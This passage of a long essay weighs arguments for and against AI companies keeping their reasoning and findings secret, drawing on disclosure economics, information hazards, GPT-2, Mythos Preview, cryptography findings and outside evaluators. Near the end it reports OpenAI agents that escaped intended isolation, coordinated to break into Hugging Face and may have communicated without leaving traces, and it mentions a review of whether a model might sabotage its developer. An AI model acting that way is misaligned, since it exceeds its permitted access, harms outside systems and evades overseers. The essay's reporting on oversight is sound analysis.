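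The argument also assumes that a company loses little by explaining a decision. Suppose it loses 10 points because rivals learn something useful. In Smith's version of the model, companies below 20 then stay quiet and outsiders score silence at 10. This barely weakens the argument, since the silent companies still have the worst reasons. The argument is much weaker if companies with better reasons lose more by explaining them. A company that delayed releasing a model after finding that the model could help amateurs make a weapon has an excellent reason for the delay, but also the strongest grounds for keeping the details secret. Smith mentions a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which very good news provokes someone else into harming the firm, so firms disclose only moderate results. Outsiders who assumed the worst about every silent firm in that model would badly misjudge those with very good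 news.

Unravelling also depends on the audience agreeing about which reasons are good. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) concerns senders who are unsure what their audience wants. AI companies are often in this position. A company that said "We delayed the model because we think the whole industry is moving too fast" would please many safety advocates and alarm investors. A company that says nothing may therefore be avoiding a quarrel rather than hiding something disgraceful.

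### When some organisations cannot explain

Economists have also studied what happens when outsiders don't know whether the silent party could speak. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In the resulting model, some managers have no information and cannot prove it. Smith notes that the same mathematics applies to managers who have information but cannot credibly pass it on. An organisation that has promised a source confidentiality is in much the same position, as OpenAI's directors were if they kept quiet to protect Mira Murati.

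Let p be the share of companies that cannot explain themselves, whatever their reasons are worth. They average 50, like companies in general. The remaining companies, a share 1 − p, can choose, and those with scores below some threshold T keep quiet. They make up a share (1 − p)T/100 of all companies and average T/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so T must also be the score that outsiders give to silence, which is the average of everyone who is silent:

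T = [50p + (1 − p)(T/100)(T/2)] / [p + (1 − p)(T/100)]

Multiplying out gives p(T − 50) + (1 − p)T²/200 = 0, and the positive solution is

T = 100√p / (1 + √p)

The score outsiders give to silence falls from about 41 to about 24 when the share of companies that cannot explain themselves falls from half to a tenth.

| Companies that cannot explain | Score outsiders give to silence | Silent companies that could have explained |
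|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 41 | 29% |
| 1 in 10 | 24 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 90% |

Companies with good grounds for silence lose trust when companies without such grounds also stay silent. Suppose that ten out of 100 companies cannot explain themselves. They deserve an average trust score of 50 but each gets 24, so together they lose about 260 points. About 22 others could explain themselves but choose to stay silent so that they can't be told apart from those ten. These deserve 12 on average and also get 24, so together they gain the same 260 points. An honest company that deserves 90 but cannot explain itself loses 66.

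This gives organisations with real secrets a reason to want everyone else to explain themselves. If all the companies that could speak did so, outsiders would know that the silent ones had no choice, and would score them at 50. But such a norm needs enforcing, because once silent companies score 50, any company that deserves less is better off keeping quiet. A company that cannot speak would also do better if it could prove this, but a company with nothing to discuss can just as easily say "we have a reason that we can't discuss". According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme of later models is that unravelling fails when people cannot prove that they lack evidence.

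An organisation that deals with the same people for years can also distinguish itself from those that conceal information by building a reputation for being forthcoming. Smith observes that managers often volunteer bad news, which the basic models cannot explain, and suggests that some may be building such a reputation. Disclosing now also commits an organisation to disclosing later, because a later silence would be harder to explain. Jin and colleagues cite work by Grubb on firms that withhold even good news to avoid this difficulty. People who want organisations to give their reasons would consider the difficulty an advantage.

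### Reasoning that nobody can check

The economic argument is about how outsiders judge an organisation that knows whether its reasons are good. Organisations often don't know this, and a separate argument for publishing their reasoning is that somebody outside might spot a mistake in it.

AI safety researchers have argued about whether to keep their own reasoning secret. Some kept private their reasons for expecting human-level AI by a certain date, because explaining which techniques might combine to produce it could help somebody build it. Critics on online AI strategy forums answered that untested reasoning is more likely to be wrong, so the forecasters could end up doing less relevant research. They also argued that everyone else has to work out the same arguments again and guess whom to trust, that people find it harder to coordinate around arguments they have never seen, and that researchers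 outside the field have less reason to take it seriously. As a compromise, they proposed that forecasters publish their forecasts and say roughly how much of each rested on arguments too sensitive to share.

Supporters of this view make the hard-to-answer point that publishing a private argument does less harm the more likely the argument is to be mistaken, because a method that doesn't work is little use to anyone. Researchers who are unsure of their reasoning therefore need criticism more and have less to fear from disclosure.

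Defenders of privacy replied that giving only the safe reasons can mislead, because listeners who hear three of someone's five reasons may think they have heard them all. They added that even a hint can reveal something secret. One defender cited the Space Shuttle, whose official justification, that it would save money, did not make sense. On this account, the Soviets assumed that the Americans must have a secret use for it and built a copy to be ready. If there had been such a use, the Soviets might have found it just by asking what the Americans knew.

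A harder case is a researcher who has found something dangerous and cannot explain the danger without revealing the finding. Like Dye's silent companies, this researcher loses reputation without having done anything wrong. Researchers who expect that penalty may avoid dangerous subjects, including some that a responsible person ought to study. The critics thought such cases were very rare, because a researcher can nearly always argue in general terms, point to historical parallels, or show the material to a person whom both sides trust. If someone refuses to do any of these, they said, an innocent explanation is possible but unlikely, and some loss of reputation is fair. This follows from the formula above, in which silence is valued less as p gets smaller.

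Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, took the argument much further. Connor Leahy runs the AI safety company Conjecture. He and Alfour complained that many people in AI safety privately wanted all progress towards AGI to stop but publicly backed responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards or pause when its models reach certain levels of ability. They called this lying because it predictably leaves others with false beliefs. It also made coordination harder. When Leahy and Alfour called for a halt, people told them they were a minority even among safety advocates. If many advocates agreed with them but kept quiet, each would have thought there was nobody else to join.

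Several people disputed the facts. Paul Christiano, whom the essay accused of the "loudest silence", replied that he had never hidden his views. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that many of those accused did not hold the belief they were said to be hiding. He roughly estimated the chance of doom at 35 per cent, falling to 25 per cent if the US government paused the scaling-up of models, but to 5 per cent under a good regulator that enforced something like the scaling policies. Someone with those estimates can campaign for regulation without hiding a preference for a pause. Readers could see this only because Greenblatt had published his estimates, which shows the value of giving reasons.

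Others objected to the word "lying". Greenblatt pointed out that people who campaign for fewer nuclear weapons do not lie by failing to add that world peace would be better still. Another commenter described advocates who talk to officials about AI-designed bioweapons because that danger sounds more plausible than an AI takeover, although a takeover worries them more. The commenter thought these advocates would be lying if they played down the takeover risk when asked about it directly, but not if they didn't raise it. That seems the better use of the word, and it fits O'Neill's distinction between secrecy and deception. Leahy and Alfour's point about coordination still holds, though, because an official who has heard only about bioweapons will prepare only for them.

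Their own side also faced complaints about secrecy. Control AI, a campaign against the scaling policies, had been running anonymously, and Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, complained about this in the replies. Another commenter noted that the campaign's website had just begun naming its director, Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture.

The essay prompted *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and OliviaJ, a former Conjecture employee who had moved to Washington. Habryka had some sympathy for people who don't bring up human extinction at every meeting, since the idea takes a long time to explain and listeners tend to mistake it for something familiar. He objected much more to people who recruited friends into government posts and then asked them to play down the friendship. OliviaJ had received such requests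 and disliked them, because anyone who answered honestly would seem to be letting the others down.

Habryka's main fear was an "irrecoverable loss of trust". If the public discovers that a close-knit group has been hiding its connections, people cannot tell who else belongs to it, so it is reasonable to suspect everyone. He thought the fraud at FTX, whose founder had been gaining influence in Washington, had given the public a good reason to ask about these connections. In terms of Dye's model, people who have caught one member of a group hiding something will think fewer of its silent members have an innocent explanation.

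OliviaJ gave the case for discretion. She had heard of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned extinction, and she thought journalists who reported a link to effective altruism usually brought up FTX and left out the movement's years of work on AI risk. But she was glad that Politico had exposed some of the connections, and thought this had so far done very little to block the group's work. If she was right, the advocates had been overestimating how much honesty would hurt their work.

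### Whether secrecy corrupts

The physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz thought that secrecy also changes the organisations that practise it. In "The Weapon of Openness", an essay for the Foresight Institute about military technology in a long peacetime rivalry, Kantrowitz (1989) argued that a democracy gains more from openness than its adversaries do.

The argument starts from how projects correct mistakes. Kantrowitz separates ordinary errors, which people can fix without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. A critic in open science can attack a cherished error at a conference or in a journal, but a critic in a secret project has to win a political fight inside the hierarchy against the people who cherish it. An AI company's belief that its safeguards work could easily become such an error,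 since a great deal of money depends on it.

Secrecy then spreads, because employees notice that colleagues who hide their failures get away with it. Kantrowitz quotes an order by President Reagan that forbade officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment, and takes the list to show what officials use secrecy for. This kind of corruption takes time to pass from person to person, so on this account secrecy works in an emergency but fails as a permanent arrangement. Kantrowitz uses the delay to explain why secret projects did so well in the Second World War, because their staff had come from open science and brought its habits with them.

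Kantrowitz's best example is cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians because it might show other countries that their own codes were weak. The objection made sense only if those countries' secret agencies would miss what a few people working in the open would find. Kantrowitz asked why America's own secret agencies would not miss such things too.

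The usual reply is that secret organisations have lasted for decades without obvious decay. The NSA, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and large defence contractors do not look dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important method of breaking codes, years before academics published it. Private companies also develop most of their products in secret, and many do very well.

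This reply weakens the claim that the harm from secrecy steadily grows, for which Kantrowitz offers little evidence. If the harm stays constant, an organisation can reasonably accept it for as long as the benefits are larger. The reply is less convincing as a defence of secret organisations in general. Their budgets grew over the same decades, which could have masked a decline, and outsiders hear about the successes more readily than the waste. Customers also eventually try an ordinary company's product, a test that secret agencies do not face. Customers can judge whether an AI model writes good code, but they cannot easily tell whether the company ignored a warning before releasing it.

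Kantrowitz thought it perfectly justifiable to hide the positions of submarines, but "disastrously divisive" to keep activities secret just to avoid the difficulty of explaining policy choices. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American classification, describes how officials invite the public to assume that anyone with the same information would agree with them. It warns that using secrecy to limit debate in this way can undermine a government's credibility and efficiency. On both accounts, a company may be justified in hiding how its model broke into a network, but not why it released the model anyway.

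OpenAI's exit agreements are a good example of secrecy protecting a mistake from criticism. Under the agreements, former employees who criticised the company could lose equity they had already earned. According to press reports in May 2024, the agreements also forbade them to reveal that they had promised not to criticise it. People still working at OpenAI therefore could not learn the terms from colleagues who had left, and had little chance to object before leaving themselves. Publishing the terms would not have helped anyone build a weapon or copy a product. After the press published them, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise.

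The case supports Kantrowitz's claim that secrecy protects errors, but not his claim that the problem gets worse with time, since a company can write a bad clause into its first contract. OpenAI was not the only company to use such agreements. In a statement that appears in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Anthropic said that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with it was free to say so, and that it would not enforce past agreements against people raising safety concerns. It regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Before that statement, a cautious former employee would have kept quiet about having signed one.

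## The view that disclosure can do harm

Defenders of silence are thinking of facts that would help people do harm or expose someone who spoke in confidence. An organisation that publishes such facts cannot take them back. These cases are harder to judge than OpenAI's exit agreements, whose secrecy protected only the company.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom wanted to show that true information can do harm, as lies and mistakes can.

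Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a data hazard, because someone could use it to make the virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, such as the idea that splitting atoms could make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. If defenders loudly worry about one of the many weapons an enemy could pursue, the enemy learns where to look.

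Idea and attention hazards complicate the rule that a company may hide how its model broke into a network but should explain its decisions. A company that says "We stopped the release because the model can do X" reveals to rivals and criminals that X is possible. Knowing this is usually much less useful to them than having instructions, but it is still of some use.

The argument for caution is that a lab can publish a finding later but cannot make people forget it once it is published. Suppose a finding has a 90 per cent chance of being harmless, in which case publishing it is worth 20, and a 10 per cent chance of causing damage of 100. Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 on average. Now suppose that three months of checking would show whether the finding is harmless, but the delay would reduce the benefit from 20 to 18. The lab would then publish only if the finding was harmless,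 which is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 on average. Waiting is therefore about twice as good as publishing now, even though publishing now is better than never publishing.

This works only if the lab learns something while it waits, so it justifies a delay for checking but not a secret that nobody is reviewing. Silence can also do permanent damage. If the finding is a software flaw that criminals already know about, the people they attack during those three months cannot undo the attack.

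The risk of a harmful disclosure rises when several labs hold the same secret. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem. If ten labs have the same dangerous finding, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The paper proposes that each lab give weight to the others' judgement. Labs can do this only if they share their views, so even people who want to keep a finding from the public have a reason to discuss it with their rivals.

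In his 2011 paper, Bostrom allowed that the right policy might be an almost unlimited commitment to free inquiry, and he did not conclude that secrecy is generally best. He wrote that the strongest reason for such a commitment may be that norms of honest reporting are fragile, and people who allow themselves convenient exceptions could destroy them.

### The bird flu papers and GPT-2

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In December a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the teams' conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

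Many flu researchers objected that health laboratories needed those details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Officials could not find a workable way to send the full papers only to people with a good reason to read them. In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

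Nobody is known to have used the papers to start an outbreak. That could mean the danger was small, or that nobody with the necessary skill wanted to. The American government brought in rules for reviewing such research in advance, stopped funding some of it in 2014, and resumed under a stricter review in 2017. The dispute also made the papers famous, an attention hazard the board could hardly have avoided once it had objected. Still, the board had said what it wanted to remove and why, so its critics could argue about the actual harms and benefits, and some of its members changed their votes.

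OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 was harder to dispute, because outsiders could see less. The model wrote unusually fluent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a much smaller version instead. Other researchers could try that version and read samples from the full one, but could not test how dangerous the full one was. Some accused the company of seeking publicity.

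OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had already trained and published their own version. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, had also built a copy and planned to release it, but decided against it after talking to OpenAI's staff and others. He argued that the field needed to get used to caution before somebody made something truly dangerous. In 2023 Leahy called safety advocates cowards for keeping quiet about their views. The two positions are compatible, since someone who supports withholding a model can still object to people withholding their opinions about what governments should do.

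The staged release delayed access to the full model by nine months at most, and by less because others copied the model before then. It may have been a sensible precaution against a danger that turned out to be small. But the public saw an AI company warn about a model that most people later found harmless, which made the next warning easier to dismiss.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld both the model and most of the software flaws the model had found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's stated reason was that the model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so defenders would need time to fix their systems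 before attackers got something similar.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that more than 99 per cent of the software flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so describing them would have been irresponsible. They admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and offered a hash commitment as a partial substitute for disclosure.

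A hash function is a calculation that turns any document into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string, or write a different document that gives the same string. Anthropic published strings for documents about several software flaws that it could not yet describe publicly. It promised to publish the documents once the people responsible for the software had dealt with the flaws, and no later than 135 days after telling them. Anyone can then repeat the calculation to confirm that Anthropic already had the documents in April. Until then the strings prove very little, because readers cannot tell whether they stand for serious flaws, though a company that was bluffing would be found out by the deadline it had set.

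Anthropic also published a long report on the model's abilities and failings, its first for a model it was not putting on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributed the restriction largely to the model's hacking skills. A footnote added that the company's responsible scaling policy had not required the decision, which made the restriction harder for outsiders to assess because they had no rule to compare it with. Anthropic did make ending the restriction conditional on better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

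Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were good enough. The release fits the condition the company had set, provided that the new safeguards work, but it looks suspicious to anyone who remembers only the warning.

Reactions in April depended on how much people were willing to take on trust. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he found the risks credible and thought the extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that Anthropic had announced a powerful model that "you can’t evaluate yourself". The sceptic accepted some of the results but wanted to know how the model had been set up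 to find the flaws and how much people had helped.

By June, outsiders could answer part of this without seeing any unfixed flaws. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had reported a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) then gathered all the public evidence it could find. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured the ability to exploit known flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

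Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so companies may have been searching harder. The lead maintainer of curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, received a report of one minor flaw found by the model and saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

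The review also cleared up a confusion that limited access had probably prolonged. Some critics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that some of the tests behind this comparison had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, as the critics had said. Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger version.

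Anthropic's warning therefore held up for exploiting flaws but remained uncertain for finding them. It fared better than OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, in large part because of the people to whom Anthropic gave access.

### Broken codes and dangerous hints

Anthropic faced a similar decision that November. An unreleased Claude model had found a new way for a future quantum computer to attack some kinds of lattice cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the work on 30 November, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). Computer security researchers normally hold back a finding while experts assess it.

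Once the four papers were published, with proofs that a computer can verify, outsiders could check nearly everything. Three of the papers supported the security of lattice codes. An expert assessment released the same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), judged that the attack fell far short of breaking the current American standards. The number of operations it would need is at least 302 digits long, far more than known attacks require. The group expected others to improve the method but could not say whether that would ever make it practical.

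The two weeks before publication went much less well. Martin (2026) describes false claims on social media that somebody had broken RSA, an older code that protects much of the internet, in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. One cryptographer, who had seen a result, posted that it was "very significant" but did not concern RSA. Tangermann (2026) recounts in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that an Anthropic engineer shared a link to a statement the review group had not yet published. Elon Musk said he was hearing the RSA rumour too, and on the morning of 30 November Germany's cybersecurity agency announced that it was examining the claim. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* also mentions vague posts by employees. These hints might have caused more alarm than complete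 silence would have, or than a short official statement that the finding concerned lattices, did not affect RSA and would be published on a given date.

On 2 December, three US agencies stated that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that readers could not tell whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, without saying that anyone had weakened them.

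The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's papers. He would not name the affected methods and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Press reports traced the warnings to unpublished findings by both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi 2026).

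Outsiders could check almost none of this. A second government had vouched for the discovery, but had learned of it from the first government. Yet Whitehouse cleared up one serious confusion in a few words and gave attackers little they did not already have, and American officials could have said the same a day earlier.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI companies to go further and report which systems their models had tried and failed to break, and how much effort they had made. Such reports would be useful, because a code that has survived a determined attack deserves more confidence. But if a company regularly reported that RSA had survived and then left it out one month, people would guess that its models had broken it. A company that wants to be able to keep a secret about RSA therefore has to stay silent about it even when it has nothing to hide. This is a respectable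 reason for refusing to comment, but it also makes such refusals hard to interpret.

Even a hint that reveals very little can be dangerous. Suppose security researchers find a serious flaw in a programming language that many websites use. Researchers usually keep such flaws private until a fix is ready, to give defenders a head start. If word got out early, attackers could use AI to turn the rumour into a working attack before websites had installed the fix.

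The best new argument for secrecy may be that AI models make hints more dangerous. The danger of a hint depends on how easily somebody can fill in the rest, and models that search code cheaply make that easier, so a sentence that was safe to publish in 2019 may not be safe now.

### Silence for reasons other than danger

Most organisational secrets would be of no use to an attacker. Some protect people, as when OpenAI's directors kept quiet to protect Mira Murati. If a company dismisses a researcher for misconduct, a full explanation would mean publicly accusing a named person, who may sue, and perhaps identifying the colleagues who complained. Lawyers may also advise silence because an opponent can quote any public explanation in court.

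Companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets, and they sometimes cite this reason alongside safety. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of such models as reasons for leaving out details of the model's size, hardware and training. Giving both reasons was more honest than citing only safety, but readers still could not tell which details were dangerous to publish and which were only commercially valuable.

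Explaining decisions also takes work. Open Philanthropy, the large funder linked to effective altruism, set out to publish the reasoning behind its grants and found this much harder than it had expected. In a 2014 post on the challenges of transparency, it wrote that it was no longer mystified that other foundations publish so little.

Publishing can put Open Philanthropy's reputation at risk. Readers rarely check every claim, so they rely on the funder to be careful, and a sloppy page could make them stop. Grant decisions also involve a lot of guesswork. Another funder once told Open Philanthropy's staff that they would rather not publish their reasoning because it fell short of academic standards and would not seem credible. Open Philanthropy responded by labelling guesses as guesses and having a second member of staff check most public pages, both of which take time.

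Writing about a grant was also difficult because it meant writing about the recipient. If Open Philanthropy published harsh assessments without warning, good organisations might stop applying. It therefore showed them drafts and sometimes negotiated the wording for weeks or months. Organisations under consideration as top charities could also withdraw, in which case a page would record only that they had declined to take part.

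Open Philanthropy nevertheless judged that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Writing forced its staff to think more clearly, and grantees corrected them on important points. Readers who doubted a claim could trace it to the evidence, which made the funder more credible even to people who never did so. Open Philanthropy also thought that openness would take far less effort if other organisations practised it too, because grantees would know what to expect.

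Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky later became less enthusiastic about publishing reasoning. In 2007 he had accused large foundations of astonishing arrogance for keeping theirs confidential. After almost ten years of publishing his own, he could hardly think of a case in which a stranger's public comment had raised an important new point and changed the organisation's mind. Useful criticism came mostly from a small number of well-informed people who were already in touch with it. He had also come to worry more about people who quote an organisation in bad faith, since many readers never correct their first impression.

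This is evidence against the hope that outside readers will spot mistakes, but it is limited because Karnofsky was judging the quality of criticism of his own work. He conceded that people tend to value openness when they are outsiders who want information, and less once they become insiders. He still thought publishing was worthwhile, partly because it helped sympathetic readers become the informed critics he relied on. Several readers replied that he was counting only the benefits to Open Philanthropy. They said that its published research had saved one of them months of work, and that a better-informed funder has more to teach others, even if it has less to learn from them.

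### MIRI's policy of not publishing by default

Most of these organisations treated secrecy as an exception, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, made it the default. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

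Soares feared that work meant to make AI safer might also help others build it sooner. He also wanted researchers to be able to pursue an idea without asking at each step whether it would be safe to publish. He acknowledged that the policy would make the institute's work harder for outsiders to evaluate.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that its leaders no longer had enough hope in this research to keep it as their main effort. Donors and other researchers had seen little of the work, so they could not tell whether the approach was wrong or poorly executed, and someone else may repeat it. The asymmetry argument supports the policy less once a line of research has failed, because the research is then less likely to help anyone build a dangerous system and nobody is still checking it.

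Secrecy inside the institute drew sharper criticism. A former researcher objected to a rule that colleagues should not ask each other what they were working on. The researcher thought the rule hid only who was doing secret work, and that knowing this would tell a rival almost nothing about AI. Letting people say "I'm on a secret project, but I can't say which" would have protected the ideas just as well and isolated people less. The researcher concluded that the rule's real function might be to control staff.

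One reader suggested that many researchers may have preferred the rule because keeping quiet about everything is easier than remembering which facts they may share. The researcher answered that the policy was compulsory, which weakens the defence but does not establish a motive, since managers often adopt clumsy rules out of caution. The criticism of the rule itself is more persuasive, and resembles Kantrowitz's complaint that secrecy spreads from information that must be protected to everything related to it.

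### Danger as an excuse

The main objection to this view is that danger is a convenient excuse for secrecy. The people who decide whether a fact is too dangerous to publish are often the people it would embarrass, and outsiders cannot check the decision without learning the fact. Bostrom's list of information hazards includes embarrassment, meaning damage to someone's reputation from true facts about them. A company that hid a humiliating safety test could therefore correctly call it an information hazard.

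Defenders of silence can reply that an organisation can often explain its silence without revealing the secret. Carlini and colleagues did this when they wrote that more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed. Readers could learn from that sentence what kind of harm was possible, who was at risk and what event would end the silence, while an attacker could learn very little. A charity that withdrew from Open Philanthropy's process left a one-line notice, so readers at least knew there was a gap. Even a company protecting a trade secret can give that as its reason.

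If disclosure could do harm, outsiders may have to accept that a company will not publish its evidence. They can still reasonably ask what kind of harm it fears, which questions the secret does not affect, who else has seen the material and when the company will review the decision. If it answers none of these questions, danger is usually not the reason.

The answers could still be false, since anyone can claim to be protecting the public. A deadline exposes a false claim only if the secret will eventually come out. For secrets that must be kept indefinitely, such as how to make a weapon, the company would have to show the material to someone the public trusts, and people dispute even those examiners' reports.

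Sometimes explaining why something is secret also reveals the secret. If OpenAI's directors had announced that they were protecting people who had spoken to them in confidence, the staff would soon have been guessing which of a handful of executives had done so.

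## The view that independent examiners should see what the public cannot

A company that cannot publish its evidence can still show it to an outside examiner, who tells the public what it supports. O'Neill wanted specialised institutions to account for themselves in roughly this way, and by late 2026 the leading AI companies had accepted the idea in principle. Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed, under an agreement with the White House called the Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

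Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company does not publish everything. Some of the information would be useful to malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore planned to give evaluators deep access and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. The public also benefits from keeping dangerous details from attackers, but it gains much less from protecting a company's trade secrets, which are the subject of most disputes about examiners.

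### How an examination works

The company being examined usually chooses the evaluator and negotiates the questions, and sometimes it also pays. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although Anthropic said when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. METR, the nonprofit that has done much of this work, takes no payment from the companies.

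The evaluator then gets access, which can range from a few documents to working in the company's offices. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of an Anthropic risk report, used five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In October 2026, six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do.

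The company reads a draft before publication and asks for cuts. METR (2025) disclosed in October that it had reviewed OpenAI's safety tests on an open-weight model under a nondisclosure agreement, which required it to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. Under Anthropic's looser 2026 terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides which passages belong in them.

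What the public finally gets may be an overall verdict, a redacted report or a report with its evidence.

| What the evaluator publishes | What readers can check | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | Almost nothing | The evaluator's honesty and judgement, and the quality of its access |
| Redacted report | Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence that remains | That the missing evidence would not change the conclusions |
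| Report with its evidence | The conclusions themselves | That the data are genuine and complete |

An overall verdict is worth only as much as the evaluator's reputation. Suppose an honest, competent evaluator would clear 90 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule, a favourable verdict multiplies the odds that a system is safe by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Now suppose readers think there is a probability q that the evaluator would clear anything the company showed it. The multiplier becomes

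[0.9(1 − q) + q] / [0.2(1 − q) + q]

A favourable verdict multiplies the odds of safety by only about 3.3 if q, the probability that the evaluator clears everything, is one in ten, and by about 1.6 if q is one half. An unfavourable verdict multiplies the odds of danger by 0.8/0.1, or 8, whatever q is, because an evaluator that clears everything never gives one. Readers who suspect that an evaluator is too friendly should therefore give less weight to its favourable verdicts, but need not discount its unfavourable ones.

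Redacted reports give readers some idea of q, especially if the evaluator comments on the redactions. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR read the unredacted report and published a review of both Anthropic's argument and its redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so. Readers must trust METR on this, but the claim is specific enough that a former employee or a leak could prove it false.

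### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another during a test of hacking ability. The company let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August and describes the investigation's terms and weaknesses in unusual detail.

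Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then on contract from another research group, Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they questioned how it had put together the data, and they spent six days there in all. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, so agents that had communicated without leaving those signs could have been missing. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set.

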